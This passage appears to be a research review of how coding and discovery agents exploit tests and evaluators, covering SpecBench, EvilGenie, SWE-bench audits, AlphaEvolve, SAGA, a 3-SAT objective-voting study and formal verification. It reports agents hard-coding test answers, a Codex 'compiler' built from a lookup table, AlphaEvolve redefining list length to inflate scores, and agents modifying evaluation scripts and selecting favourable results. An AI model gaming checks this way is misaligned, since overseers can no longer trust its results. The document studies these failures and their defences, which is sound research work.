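Nearly all the agents came close to a perfect visible score, but their hidden scores varied widely. The gap grew with the size of the reference version. The abstract gives the increase as 28 points for every tenfold increase in code, while the main text gives about 27 at the 90th percentile, the level exceeded by the worst tenth of runs. The fit is loose, with size accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks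 over 25,000 lines.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of interactions between features, which grows much faster than the number of features. The benchmark's design probably contributes too, because the longest tasks have about nine times as much reference code as the shortest but almost the same number of visible tests (an average of 54, against 53). A real project that added tests as it grew might see a smaller increase.

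More searching didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse, as the earlier arithmetic of selection would suggest. The researchers paired the agents with three search methods. Linear improves one program step by step and returns the last version, and Autoresearch does the same but keeps the best version so far. AIDE keeps a tree of programs and extends the most promising one. No method was consistently best. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points with all three. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, got its best hidden score with AIDE, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest gap with that method.

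Three of the paper's four authors, Srikanth, Wu and Jiang, also co-wrote *AIDE* (2025), which introduced the AIDE method. The mixed results do not make AIDE look especially good, and the worst exploit in the paper came from an AIDE run.

In that run, Codex had to write a compiler for the C language. It compiled the visible test programs with GCC, an existing compiler, and stored what each one printed in a 2,900-line table. When the finished "compiler" received one of those programs, it looked up the answer and produced code that printed it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE selected the table because its visible score was higher.

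### Gaming or lack of skill

The lookup table is an exploit, but most of the gap does not look like exploitation. Models that scored lower on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had larger gaps, which could simply reflect weaker programming ability. Ishibashi and colleagues found the opposite pattern for crude exploits on the circle problem, where the stronger model produced more.

Combining features is harder than implementing them separately, so even an honest programmer's code would show some gap between tests of single features and tests that combine them. If each feature worked correctly in 90% of its uses, independently of the others, tests of one feature would pass 90% of the time and tests that need three would pass about 73% of the time. The gap would be 17 points without any gaming.

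Zhao and colleagues answer that the hidden tests add no requirements. A program that met the specification would pass both suites, so in their view a positive gap "reflects the agent gaming the proxy". The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion is too strong, because a program that fails the hidden tests could have missed its specification through either gaming or lack of skill. Their own reading of the code suggests lack of skill, or at least poor design, in most cases. Deliberate exploits were rare, and the most common failure was the kind seen in the SQL program, which they say was not deliberate.

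They also added tests of combined features to the visible suite. On the SQL task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work once the visible tests covered it. The hidden suite for that task has only 11 tests, so each is worth about nine points. On the C compiler the gap rose by 25 points, and on several tasks it barely changed. The researchers concede part of the objection, concluding that some combinations are difficult to implement.

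A control in which the same agents built from the same specification without visible tests would help separate the two explanations. The researchers would run both suites afterwards. If the hidden score were higher without the visible tests, the tests would have diverted the agents' effort. If it were the same or lower, the gap would mostly reflect difficulty. Ma and colleagues included such a control, but the SpecBench experiments did not.

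A program that passed the visible tests of single features but failed new ones of the same kind would be fitted to the particular tests. If it passed the new ones too and failed only tests that combine features, its author probably struggled with the design.

Another approach is to use tests that an agent cannot pass honestly. ImpossibleBench, which Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) discuss in *EvilGenie*, alters tests so that they contradict the task or each other. An agent that passes them all must have ignored the task or tampered with the tests. The benchmark measures how readily an agent games a test, but not how often it does so in ordinary work.

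The SpecBench paper reports one gap that cannot have come from gaming its visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6, under continuous human supervision, had written a 186,000-line C compiler before Zhao and colleagues ran their tests on it. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler accepted, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. Its developers had relied on GCC's "torture" suite of more than 900 programs, which checks that correct programs run correctly but not that a compiler rejects invalid ones.

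The hidden score also overstates how well the compiler works, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests come from that same torture suite. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about two-thirds of the rest. Greater programming skill would not necessarily have exposed the missing error checks, because leaving them out could not make any test in the suite fail.

These results support the warning that large software can pass every test and still be much worse than its test results suggest. They give much weaker support to the claim that the gap measures gaming. The ICLR workshop study on kernels offers little independent confirmation, because the same four researchers wrote it and describe it as an earlier version of SpecBench.

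### Rewriting the specification until it is rarely at fault

When a program fails a test, the mistake may lie in the specification. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, built a procedure that assigns the blame and then rewrites the text. They wanted detailed specifications of 165 open-source command-line programs, so that they could test how well agents write test suites. For each program they had the working original and a reference suite that it passed. An agent drafted the specification from the reference tests, which reverses the usual order, and the following loop then revised it:

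1. One agent writes a new program from the draft specification, and another writes new tests from it.
2. The reference tests check the new program, and the original program runs the new tests.
3. A further agent decides whether each failure is the fault of the specification or of the new program or test.
4. Where the specification is at fault, an agent corrects it or adds the missing detail.

The loop ended when the specification was to blame for fewer than 5% of the failures among the new tests.

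To call the specification contradictory in the third step, the classifying agent must copy out the sentence that conflicts with the test, and the software rejects the verdict if that sentence isn't in the text. The instructions also require the agent to run the same command on the original program and confirm that the output agrees with the test. If the text is vague or doesn't cover the behaviour, the fault is an omission, which Meyer calls "silence". But if the most natural reading would have led to the right behaviour, the agent attributes the fault to the new program, even if the specification never states that behaviour. The 5% threshold therefore depends on a judgement about how much a reader should infer.

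The detail in the revised specifications helped GPT-5.6 Sol write tests that matched the original programs' behaviour. For 30 programs with substantial documentation by their developers, it wrote one set of tests from that documentation and another from the revised specifications. The original programs passed 75.4% of the tests based on the documentation and 86.7% of those based on the revised specifications. Omissions in the documentation also caused three times as many failures per test as omissions in the revised specifications.

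All this depends on treating the original program as correct whenever the specification, the code and the tests disagree, so any bug or accident in the original becomes a requirement. In 20 cases the specification required an error message that named the exact line of source code where the original had crashed. The researchers removed these requirements by hand, and they accept that subtler accidents may remain.

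A new project has no original program to compare against, so a failed test shows only that the program and the test disagree, and somebody who knows the intent has to decide which is wrong. An agent could write a test suite to take the original's place, but TestSuiteBench found that such suites miss many faults. It used an average of about 74 altered copies of each program, called *mutants*, each of which breaks one requirement. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, wrote suites that caught 55.5% of the mutants. GPT-6 Astra's suites caught 50.1%, and the other four models stayed below 40%. Yet the programs that Opus 5 and Astra wrote from the same specifications passed about 92% of the reference tests.

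Unclear specifications do not seem to be the cause. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the original program, the share of mutants its tests caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. The tests tended to omit combinations and unusual inputs. For example, one specification described a search command that accepts several files, but Sol's tests supplied only one, so they missed a mutant that ignored the second file.

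Ordinary bugs may be easier to catch than these mutants, which the researchers refined so that each would fail as few reference tests as possible. Of the mutants, 73% fail exactly one. The 55.5% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of ordinary bugs such a suite would find.

### Tests that reject correct work

A test suite can also require more than the specification does. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a reported problem from an open-source project and the code from before the fix. The model cannot see the tests, and most of the new requirements in them come from the developers' own fix. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers screen the problems for unfair tests, which produced a set of 500 problems called SWE-bench Verified.

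OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the screening missed a good deal. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, of three kinds:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the code that a correct solution need not share.
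- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

One problem required changing a diagram tool so that it read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used any other name failed immediately. In another problem, the developers had fixed three bugs together, and the tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one.

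OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for a model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500.

Such tests favour models that remember the original fix. All the frontier models OpenAI examined could reproduce the fix or specific wording for some problems. On one task, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's history. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

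OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Agents and researchers reviewed them and judged 200 broken, while a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two estimates are compatible because some broken tasks are solvable but have weak tests, which let incomplete work pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

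The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If about 30% are broken, the broken tasks it passed make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests could explain many of these passes, and in other cases the model may have guessed or remembered the expected details. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

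During a search, an unfair test can also encourage exploits. *EvilGenie*, a benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, contains 154 programming-contest problems. Nine are ambiguous, meaning their tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem. In one of these, any pair (A, 1) is correct for a certain input, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). Three agents from 2025 tried every problem once. They hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 attempts on the ambiguous problems, against 4 of 435 on the others. Nine problems are a small sample, but the difference is large. Correcting the test would remove a reason to cheat, which stricter policing of the agent would not do.

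### How far hidden tests help

SWE-bench kept its tests hidden from the start, so hiding a test evidently doesn't make it fair. EvilGenie examines whether hidden tests catch gaming. Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to a maximum of ten, and gave the agents the rest in a file they could edit.

Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacking, and three used *heuristics*, shortcuts that work on many inputs without solving the problem in general. The other four were genuine attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. A failed hidden test therefore usually indicated reward hacking or a heuristic, but a person still had to read the code to confirm it.

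Passing the hidden tests was weaker evidence of honesty. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test. A heuristic might solve small inputs properly and print 0 for large ones, which works if the answer to most large test inputs is 0. Hidden tests drawn at random from the same collection have the same bias. Some hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests, so comparing visible and hidden scores would have missed them too.

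Language models that read the code did better. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. But the researchers hand-checked mainly the solutions that some detector had flagged, so an exploit that fooled every detector would not appear as a miss. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that ImpossibleBench found model judges much less reliable on the larger projects in SWE-bench.

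Hidden tests are more informative when they differ in kind from the visible ones. SpecBench's combined queries and invalid C programs exposed faults that more single-feature tests would probably have missed. But each added kind of test has to follow from the written task. Otherwise it can reject correct work for breaking an unstated rule, as happened in SWE-bench.

The test results must also stay out of the search. *The Check Becomes the Spec* gives good advice in recommending that some acceptance checks be kept back until the end, but it also argues that an agent cannot build to a test it cannot see. The Microsoft experiment contradicts this. Those agents never saw the test code, but they still built to the tests because they could run them as often as they liked, which one agent did 114 times.

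A hidden test becomes less useful as an independent check once the agent receives its result or the test joins the visible suite, as the tests written by Jitskit's auditor do. It may still prevent the old fault from returning, but the developer needs a new hidden test to check the software independently.

Secrecy also depends on keeping the agent away from the scoring system. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in one incident seemed to be mainly trying to learn how they were scored.

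## Research objectives revised by mathematicians and by agents

Anyone who asks an agent for a C compiler can look up what the compiler should do in the language's published standard. A mathematician looking for a new construction has no such document, and may learn which objective to set only by watching a search optimise the wrong one. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) followed 11 university mathematicians who worked this way with AlphaEvolve for three months. The mathematicians set up more than 2,300 experiments on their own problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability, and the work led to several papers.

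The researchers work at Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve's developer, and designed the interface that the mathematicians used. Their evidence comes from interviews, messages and usage logs, with no comparison group. It shows in some detail how experts revise an objective, but not how much the interface improved their results.

### From a question to an experiment

An AlphaEvolve experiment needs three artefacts from its user:

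- The *problem statement* describes the goal in ordinary language and becomes part of the language model's prompt.
- The *initial program*, or seed, is usually a naive solution.
- The *evaluation function* runs each candidate and returns its scores. AlphaEvolve cannot modify it.

Only the evaluation function decides which programs survive, but the problem statement can greatly affect what the language model proposes. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, one of which asks for the smallest set with a certain property in a finite plane of *q*² points. Without hints, the search found sets that left out roughly *q* log *q* points. The researchers then added to the prompt that a set leaving out about *q*^1.5 points was possible. With the evaluation function unchanged, the search quickly found sets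 nearly that good and eventually matched the figure.

In Bäuerle and colleagues' interface, the user types a description of the problem, and an assistant drafts all three artefacts, along with code that draws each candidate. Most participants wrote only a brief description and expected to correct the result. One deliberately avoided thinking too long about the set-up because it was easier to see the assistant's guess and fix it.

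A full experiment can take days and thousands of calls to a language model, so the user first does a *test run*, which executes the program and the evaluation function in a sandbox and displays the scores and pictures. A *critique agent* also checks the set-up for ways of cheating that the AlphaEvolve team has seen before and listed in the agent's prompt.

Bäuerle and colleagues define *intentmaking* as discovering, framing and refining a problem specification by interacting with an AI system. It alternates with *sensemaking*, which is interpreting what the search returns. For example, one participant's record for a problem about matrices begins with a series of short experiments, each stopped and restarted with changes, followed by runs lasting several days.

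The term covers both changing the goal, as Swartout and Balzer's engineer with the wild cards does, and keeping the goal but looking for a better way to score it. Most of the study's detailed examples, including its main one, are of the second kind.

### The kissing-number problem

The *kissing number* of a space is the largest number of unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. It is six in the plane, as anyone can check with coins, and 12 in three dimensions. Nobody knows the exact number in 11 dimensions.

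The study's example of an unsuitable request is asking AlphaEvolve for a new lower bound on the kissing number in 24 dimensions. The example is not ideal, because mathematicians have already proved that this number is exactly 196,560, so any reported improvement would come from an exploit or an error. The same request is reasonable in 11 dimensions, where the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, but it still had to be reformulated before a search could make progress.

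A count gives the search little guidance. If 593 spheres overlap slightly, the arrangement is invalid, and a count of valid arrangements cannot distinguish it from one that is far from valid. Georgiev and colleagues therefore fixed the number of spheres in advance and had the search find only their directions. The evaluator placed each sphere's centre 2 units from the origin, which guaranteed that the sphere touched the central one. For every pair of centres at a distance *d* less than 2, it added a penalty of 2 − *d*, so a total of zero means the arrangement is valid. Two centres 1.90 apart add 0.10, and moving them to 1.95 halves that penalty, so the score reflects partial improvements.

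The other difficulty is that a call to a language model is slow, while scoring an arrangement is fast, so asking the model for coordinates wastes most of the available computing power. Georgiev and colleagues instead had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for arrangements. In this *search mode*, each program receives the best arrangement so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it, and is scored on the best arrangement it finds. One call to the model can then start a search through millions of candidates. DeepMind's in-house users had to learn this by experience, and Bäuerle and colleagues wrote it into the assistant's instructions so that newcomers would not have to.

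AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres. The penalty is a proxy that agrees with the original question only at zero, which it usually cannot reach because computers round their arithmetic. But a total below about 10⁻²⁰ was small enough to prove mathematically that an exact arrangement exists nearby, and the proxy is sufficient when there is such a proof.

In a conversation from the user study, a similar revision was still being worked out. A participant wanted to slice every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts) as possible. AlphaEvolve easily reached a certain number, then tried new ideas with no sign of whether they were getting closer. The participant asked about partial scores but worried that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing them all. A member of the DeepMind team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge.

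Suppose the search tries to lower a score equal to the number of hyperplanes plus a penalty for each missed edge. With a penalty of 0.1, five hyperplanes that miss three edges score 5.3, which is better than the 6 scored by six hyperplanes that miss none. With a penalty of 2, the same five hyperplanes score 11, which is worse than 6, but reducing their misses from three to two still improves the score to 9. Any penalty above 1 ensures that only a complete solution can have the best possible score, because an extra hyperplane adds only 1 to the score and can always slice a missed edge. The search can then pass through incomplete solutions without being rewarded for stopping at one.

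### Exploits the mathematicians met

Bäuerle and colleagues describe reward hacking as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. In one case, the system created a new type of list and redefined its length. Python allows this because its standard length function calls the object's own method, which a program can define to return a false length. An evaluator that used this function to count points might receive ten points and record a thousand.

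The evaluation function was off limits throughout, so the exploit must have worked through the data passed to it. A safer evaluator would accept only plain numbers and build its own list from them. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), Gergely Bérczi, whose papers the study cites among its outcomes, describes an evaluator that rejects malformed outputs before computing a score. He writes that designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics is still one of the mathematician's jobs.

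The critique agent failed to prevent some such cases because it examines the set-up before launch, using a list of known tricks. The search then produces tens of thousands of programs, any of which may contain an unlisted trick. The test run is also likely to miss a rare exploit because it includes only a few candidates. Bäuerle and colleagues call the critique agent a valuable safety net, but they did not count the exploits it caught or missed, and they acknowledge that evidence for their diagnostic tools is limited.

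Participants found the remaining exploits by watching the runs. They rarely read the programs, which could exceed 1,000 lines, and looked at the score chart, the constructions and the pictures. They often knew roughly where the answer should lie. One participant said that a run that seemed to be doing well was often exploiting a loophole. When participants found a loophole, they changed the evaluation function and started again.

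As they revised, participants accumulated dozens of slightly different experiments and had trouble telling them apart. One reported that the assistant, when asked to update a single function, sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code, so a repair could create a new evaluator gap. The participants also had no strict limits on computing. A mathematician with only enough computing for three long runs would have to get more right beforehand, and the study does not show how well the method works under that limit.

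### An impossible score and its repair

Georgiev and colleagues describe one exploit in enough detail to follow from the mathematics to the repair. It arose in the first problem they tried. Take a non-negative function *f*, shift a copy of it by a distance *t*, multiply the two and integrate. The result measures how much the function overlaps its shifted copy. The aim is to keep this overlap large for every shift from 0 to 1, relative to the function's total area:

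score(*f*) = min over 0 ≤ *t* ≤ 1 of ∫ *f*(*x*) *f*(*x* + *t*) d*x* ÷ (∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*)².

Earlier work had produced functions scoring about 0.37 and proved that none can score above 0.411. Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and their evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and received an impossibly high score.

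An invented example with a simpler loophole shows how this can happen. Suppose the evaluator calculates the integrals correctly but checks only the shifts 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Let *f* consist of 20 spikes, each of height 1 and width 0.001, spaced 0.1 apart. Its area is 0.02. The smallest overlap at any checked shift is 0.01, which occurs at a shift of 1, where ten spikes line up with ten others. Dividing by the squared area, 0.0004, gives a recorded score of 25, about 60 times the proven maximum. The true score is 0 because no spikes line up at a shift of 0.05.

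Georgiev and colleagues say they would now use search mode and allow only bounded *step functions*, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. They did not rerun this problem, but the same set-up improved the known bounds on several related problems. In one of these, a function with 50,000 steps raised the best lower bound from 0.889 to 0.961.

The repair should work because the integrals of a step function are finite sums, which need no estimation. The overlap changes linearly with the shift between consecutive multiples of the step width. If the step width divides 1 evenly, the smallest overlap therefore occurs at one of these multiples, and the evaluator can check them all. Restricting the search to step functions loses very little, because narrow enough steps can approximate any bounded function closely. The written problem stays the same, and the evaluator can now measure everything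 it receives.

As with the absurd circle packings, the false scores were easy to recognise because they were mathematically impossible. The upper bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions is much weaker. The best one proven is 868, so a score of 700 spheres produced by a bug would fall within it, and someone would have to check the arrangement to find the error.

### SAGA

A chemist designing an antibiotic has no theorem to fall back on, and the scores available during a search are themselves predictions. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, argue that scientists in such fields constantly adjust their objectives by trial and error, and that agents could take over much of this work. Their system, SAGA, has an outer loop that revises the objectives and an inner loop that optimises them:

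1. A *planner* reads the scientist's goal and the latest analysis, then proposes measurable objectives and, if needed, their weights.
2. An *implementer* writes and tests a scoring function for each objective. If it finds no reliable way to compute one, it sends the plan back.
3. An *optimiser* runs the inner loop, searching for candidates with high scores. By default it uses evolutionary search with a language model.
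4. An *analyser* studies the scores and the best candidates, reports what is wrong with them and decides whether to stop.

The planner then begins the next round. In *co-pilot* mode, scientists can revise the work of both planner and analyser. In *semi-pilot* mode they comment only on the analysis, and in *autopilot* mode they do neither.

One task was to design molecules that kill the bacterium *E. coli*. With its objectives fixed, the inner loop alone raised predicted antibacterial activity but produced molecules that scored poorly on drug-likeness, or resemblance to usable drugs. In autopilot mode, the analyser detected that drug-likeness fell as activity rose across the population, and that the top molecules contained too many chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly. The planner added objectives for metabolic stability and drug-likeness, and experts later confirmed that the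 stability score was correct.

The antibiotic search multiplies its scores together so that a high score on one property does not make up for a very low score on another. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a molecule with 0.9 for activity and 0.1 for drug-likeness has the same average as one with 0.5 for both, but the first has a product of 0.09 and the second 0.25. In the materials tasks, SAGA also capped some scores, so that improving a property that was already good enough did not raise its score.

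| Task | Main comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Inner loop alone; chemical language models | More drug-like than the inner loop's molecules; more passed every metric than the language models' |
| Nanobodies (small antibodies) against a cancer target | BoltzGen and Germinal, two design systems | As good or better on most metrics, with a half to a fifth of the evaluations |
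| DNA sequences that switch genes on in liver cells | Existing models and agents | 19% to 176% better across metrics |
| Magnets and superhard materials | Inner loop alone; TextGrad, a language-model optimiser | More balanced magnets; harder and stiffer cutting materials |
| Chemical separation | Reinforcement learning for purity alone | Cheaper processes with purity still close to ideal |

The separation task has the simplest specification gap of the five. The baseline agent optimised only for purity, and it added equipment that did not improve the separation because its objective did not penalise extra equipment. SAGA added objectives for complexity and efficient use of material.

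For the superhard materials, by contrast, the written goal already asked for hardness, stiffness, suitable brittleness and stability, but the initial objectives scored only two measures of stiffness. Much of SAGA's work was to turn written requirements into scores, which closes an evaluator gap. This is useful but takes less insight than discovering a requirement nobody had mentioned. A scientist could have scored the whole written list from the start, and a fixed-objective search using that list would be a stronger baseline.

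When Du and colleagues gave the antibiotic objectives to REINVENT4, an existing molecule generator, its performance improved too. The gain therefore did not depend on SAGA's own optimiser, which is some evidence that the new objectives are good in themselves.

The team checked SAGA's results independently, using evaluation metrics that SAGA had no access to during a run and, for materials, detailed physical calculations. The hidden metrics are a fair test of whether the agents anticipate what experts care about, but a weaker test of whether a drug works, because most of them are also predictions.

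Laboratory tests are much stronger evidence. Du and colleagues had 28 of SAGA's top molecules made, and four cut the growth of *E. coli* by more than 80% when combined with a compound that makes the bacterium's outer membrane easier to penetrate. Only one of the four showed minimal toxicity to human cells at its effective dose, and they say it still needs to become more potent. Three of the 24 nanobodies bound their target. SAGA's combined score separated these three from the rest (*p* = 0.03), and no single metric did so at the usual 5% level, but three binders are too few to put much weight on this result.

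The laboratory results show that SAGA can produce a promising starting point, but not that revising the objectives helped, because the team did not make and test molecules from the fixed-objective search. Testing 28 of those as well would have measured the effect of revision far more directly than the hidden metrics do.

### A vote among 42 objectives

Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, accept that discovery systems should revise their objectives but argue against relying on one at a time. They also reject using a higher-level objective to score the others, since an optimiser could game that too. Their system keeps every objective it generates and combines them by voting. Their criticism of relying on a single objective only partly applies to SAGA, which replaces objectives between rounds but combines several within each round.

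The idea was tested on 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A solver must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a long list is satisfied. Each clause names three variables. Language-model agents wrote 414 versions of a physics-inspired solver. The system ranked these versions by 42 objectives, and an agent wrote all but the first objective.

To weight the votes, the system compares the rankings that each pair of objectives produces. It uses Kendall's τ, which is the share of solver pairs that two objectives rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. An objective's weight is proportional to

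max(*m*, 0) × 0.9^*a*,

where *m* is its median τ with all the others and *a* is its age in rounds. An objective with a median agreement of 0.6 that is five rounds old has a weight of 0.35 before scaling, slightly less than a new one with an agreement of 0.4. An objective that mostly disagrees with the others gets no vote. A *meta-agent* reviews the objectives and can raise or lower their weights.

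One case shows the benefit of revising the objective. The first objective, written by a human expert, fitted curves to a solver's results on small problems and predicted how much computation it would need at 2,000 variables. It ranked design 247 second because that solver's results on small problems happened to lie almost perfectly on a favourable curve, although the solver had never run on more than 320 variables. The vote ranked design 247 172nd and put design 340 first, which had solved most of the instances with 1,810 variables.

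Zhang and colleagues then compared ways of choosing the objective in new searches. They judged each search by its *reach*, the largest problem size at which a solver cleared more than half of 100 instances within its budget. All the searches started from a solver with a reach of 453.

| Objective used in the search | Reach after 56 new designs | Final reach |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among objectives | 905 | 1,280 |
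| Vote without the meta-agent | 905 | 905 |
| Expert's objective, never revised, first run | 1,280 | 2,560 |
| Expert's objective, never revised, second run | 640 | 640 |

A search with an unrevised objective produced the best result and the fastest solver at the largest sizes. But the same objective did poorly in its second run, and the full vote was run only once in this comparison, so the table doesn't show which method is more reliable. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the vote gives a stable ranking and is less affected by what a single objective fails to measure, which the case of design 247 supports.

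As outside checks, they used reach, which they defined by hand, and problem instances generated after the search. On fresh instances with 2,560 variables, design 340 needed a median of about 655,000 steps. A tuned version of the original solver had solved fewer than half of its instances after 25 million steps, so the median improved more than 38-fold.

All of those instances were *planted*, meaning that their generator starts from a hidden solution and builds clauses to fit it. The written goal, however, was to solve large, hard 3-SAT problems in general. On hard unplanted instances with 640 variables, design 340 needed about 124,000 steps, compared with 71,000 for the tuned original. Design 340 did better on an easier unplanted set, so its advantage depends on the kind of problem.

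None of the 42 objectives could have revealed this, because they all scored results from planted instances. The agents could change how they interpreted the experiments, but not which experiments the system ran.

### Faster revision, but still a proxy

The argument for letting agents revise objectives is that they are faster and can examine more. A chemist can look closely at a few dozen molecules, while an analyser can compute trends over a whole population every round. In SAGA's search for superhard materials, autopilot mode did about as well on the hidden metrics as the modes with human help, but in the separation task, the results varied more as people became less involved.

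The mathematicians' experience suggests the opposite. Bäuerle and colleagues conclude that treating the models as autonomous assistants was risky, and that participants succeeded by adjusting the objective step by step. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when its user was an expert in the problem. Neither paper compares an expert's revisions with an agent's on the same task, so the disagreement partly reflects differences in the work itself. An expert in a narrow area of geometry may know things that are in no model's training data, whereas textbooks cover the standard concerns of drug design.

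An agent's revised objective is still a proxy, and agreement among many such objectives is limited evidence that they are right. In the 3-SAT study, all the agents ran on GPT-5.2. A group of 23 closely correlated objectives held 74% of the votes, and the meta-agent's adjustments raised that share to 90%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the vote cannot distinguish an informed majority from an echo chamber, and they suggest drawing objectives from more diverse sources.

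Agents that are allowed to revise an objective can also make it easier. In preliminary experiments with fewer restrictions, Zhang and colleagues saw agents drift from the goal, modify the evaluation scripts and select favourable results. They therefore fixed the schedule of tests and let agents change only how the outcomes were scored. This protected the data, but it also stopped agents from changing the choice of planted instances, which most needed revising.

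SAGA currently works only with objectives that a computer can evaluate. Du and colleagues want to feed laboratory results back into its outer loop, which would correct errors that no hidden metric could expose. But once the planner had seen those results, they would no longer be an independent check, just as hidden software tests stop being one once they are seen. The team would need to make and test new molecules to get another independent check.

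## Formal specifications and machine-checked proofs

An agent that sees the results of hidden tests can fit its program to them, but repeated access to a proof checker does not help it in the same way. A proof that a sorting program works covers every list, so the agent cannot find a valid proof for a program that fails on some lists, however many times it tries.

A proof that a program is correct needs a *formal specification*, which is an exact statement of what the program should do. It usually has a *precondition*, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a *postcondition*, which describes the acceptable outputs. A *verifier* is a tool that tries to prove that a program gives an acceptable output for every input that meets the precondition. Proof assistants such as Lean check each step of a proof, whether it concerns a program or a mathematical theorem.

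A correct verifier passes only programs that meet the formal specification, although it may fail to find a proof for some that do. This removes the usual evaluator gap but not a specification gap, because the proof does not show that the person would accept the program. In the extreme case, the postcondition "true" holds for every output, so every program meets it.

### A postcondition that verifies but is too weak

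Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, gives a more realistic example. The task was to find the elements that two arrays have in common. GPT-4 wrote a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and gave it two postconditions:

1. Every value in the result occurs in both arrays.
2. No value occurs twice in the result.

Dafny proved that the program met both. The researchers who had collected such programs also reviewed the specification by hand and labelled it strong.

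For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the result should contain 4 and 5. But [4] also meets both postconditions, because 4 occurs in both arrays and appears only once in the result. The empty list meets them for any pair of arrays. A program that always returned an empty list, like the one GenProg evolved, would therefore pass the verifier.

The specification is faulty because its implication runs only one way. It requires every value in the result to be in both arrays, but it allows the result to omit values that are in both. Making the implication run both ways excludes [4] and the empty list.

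Lahiri found the fault by *symbolic testing*, which tests the specification instead of the program. His tool replaces the program with a fixed input and output and uses the verifier to check whether the postconditions hold for that pair. They should hold for the correct output and fail for altered ones. The completeness score is the share of altered outputs that the postconditions reject. This specification scored only 0.6 because it accepted the altered outputs [4] and [5].

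The tool could handle 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. Its scores mostly agreed with the human labels, but at least three specifications that people had labelled strong were too weak. One was for a method that should return the largest difference between any two elements. Its postcondition required only a number at least that large, so a program could add 1,000 to every correct answer and still satisfy it. The tests also had errors, and one gave the cube of 5 as 25.

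Symbolic testing still compares the specification only with examples of the intent. People can probably judge an example such as [4] more reliably than a formula, but a fault that no example exposes will remain.

### Tracing a failure to a requirement

VeriSpecGen uses similar tests to revise a specification while writing it. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, describe how it turns an English request into a Lean specification:

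1. A language model splits the request into separate requirements, each of which a concrete input and output can test.
2. For each requirement, the system generates correct input-output pairs, invalid inputs and wrong outputs. It records which requirement each test belongs to.
3. The model drafts the specification, with a separate clause for each requirement where possible. Lean tries to prove or disprove that the draft handles each test correctly, and a language model judges the cases that Lean cannot settle.
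4. When a test fails, the record identifies the requirement, and the model revises the corresponding clause.
5. Once every test passes, the model writes new tests designed to break the specification. Any failure restarts the revision.

Suppose the request is for the most frequent element of a list. The requirements are that the list is not empty, that no element occurs more often than the answer, and that a stated rule settles ties. In [1, 2], each number occurs once, and the tie-breaking rule makes 2 a wrong answer. If the draft specification accepts 2, the failed test points to the tie-breaking clause, and the model can revise only that clause. Counterexample-guided synthesis also uses failures to guide the next attempt.

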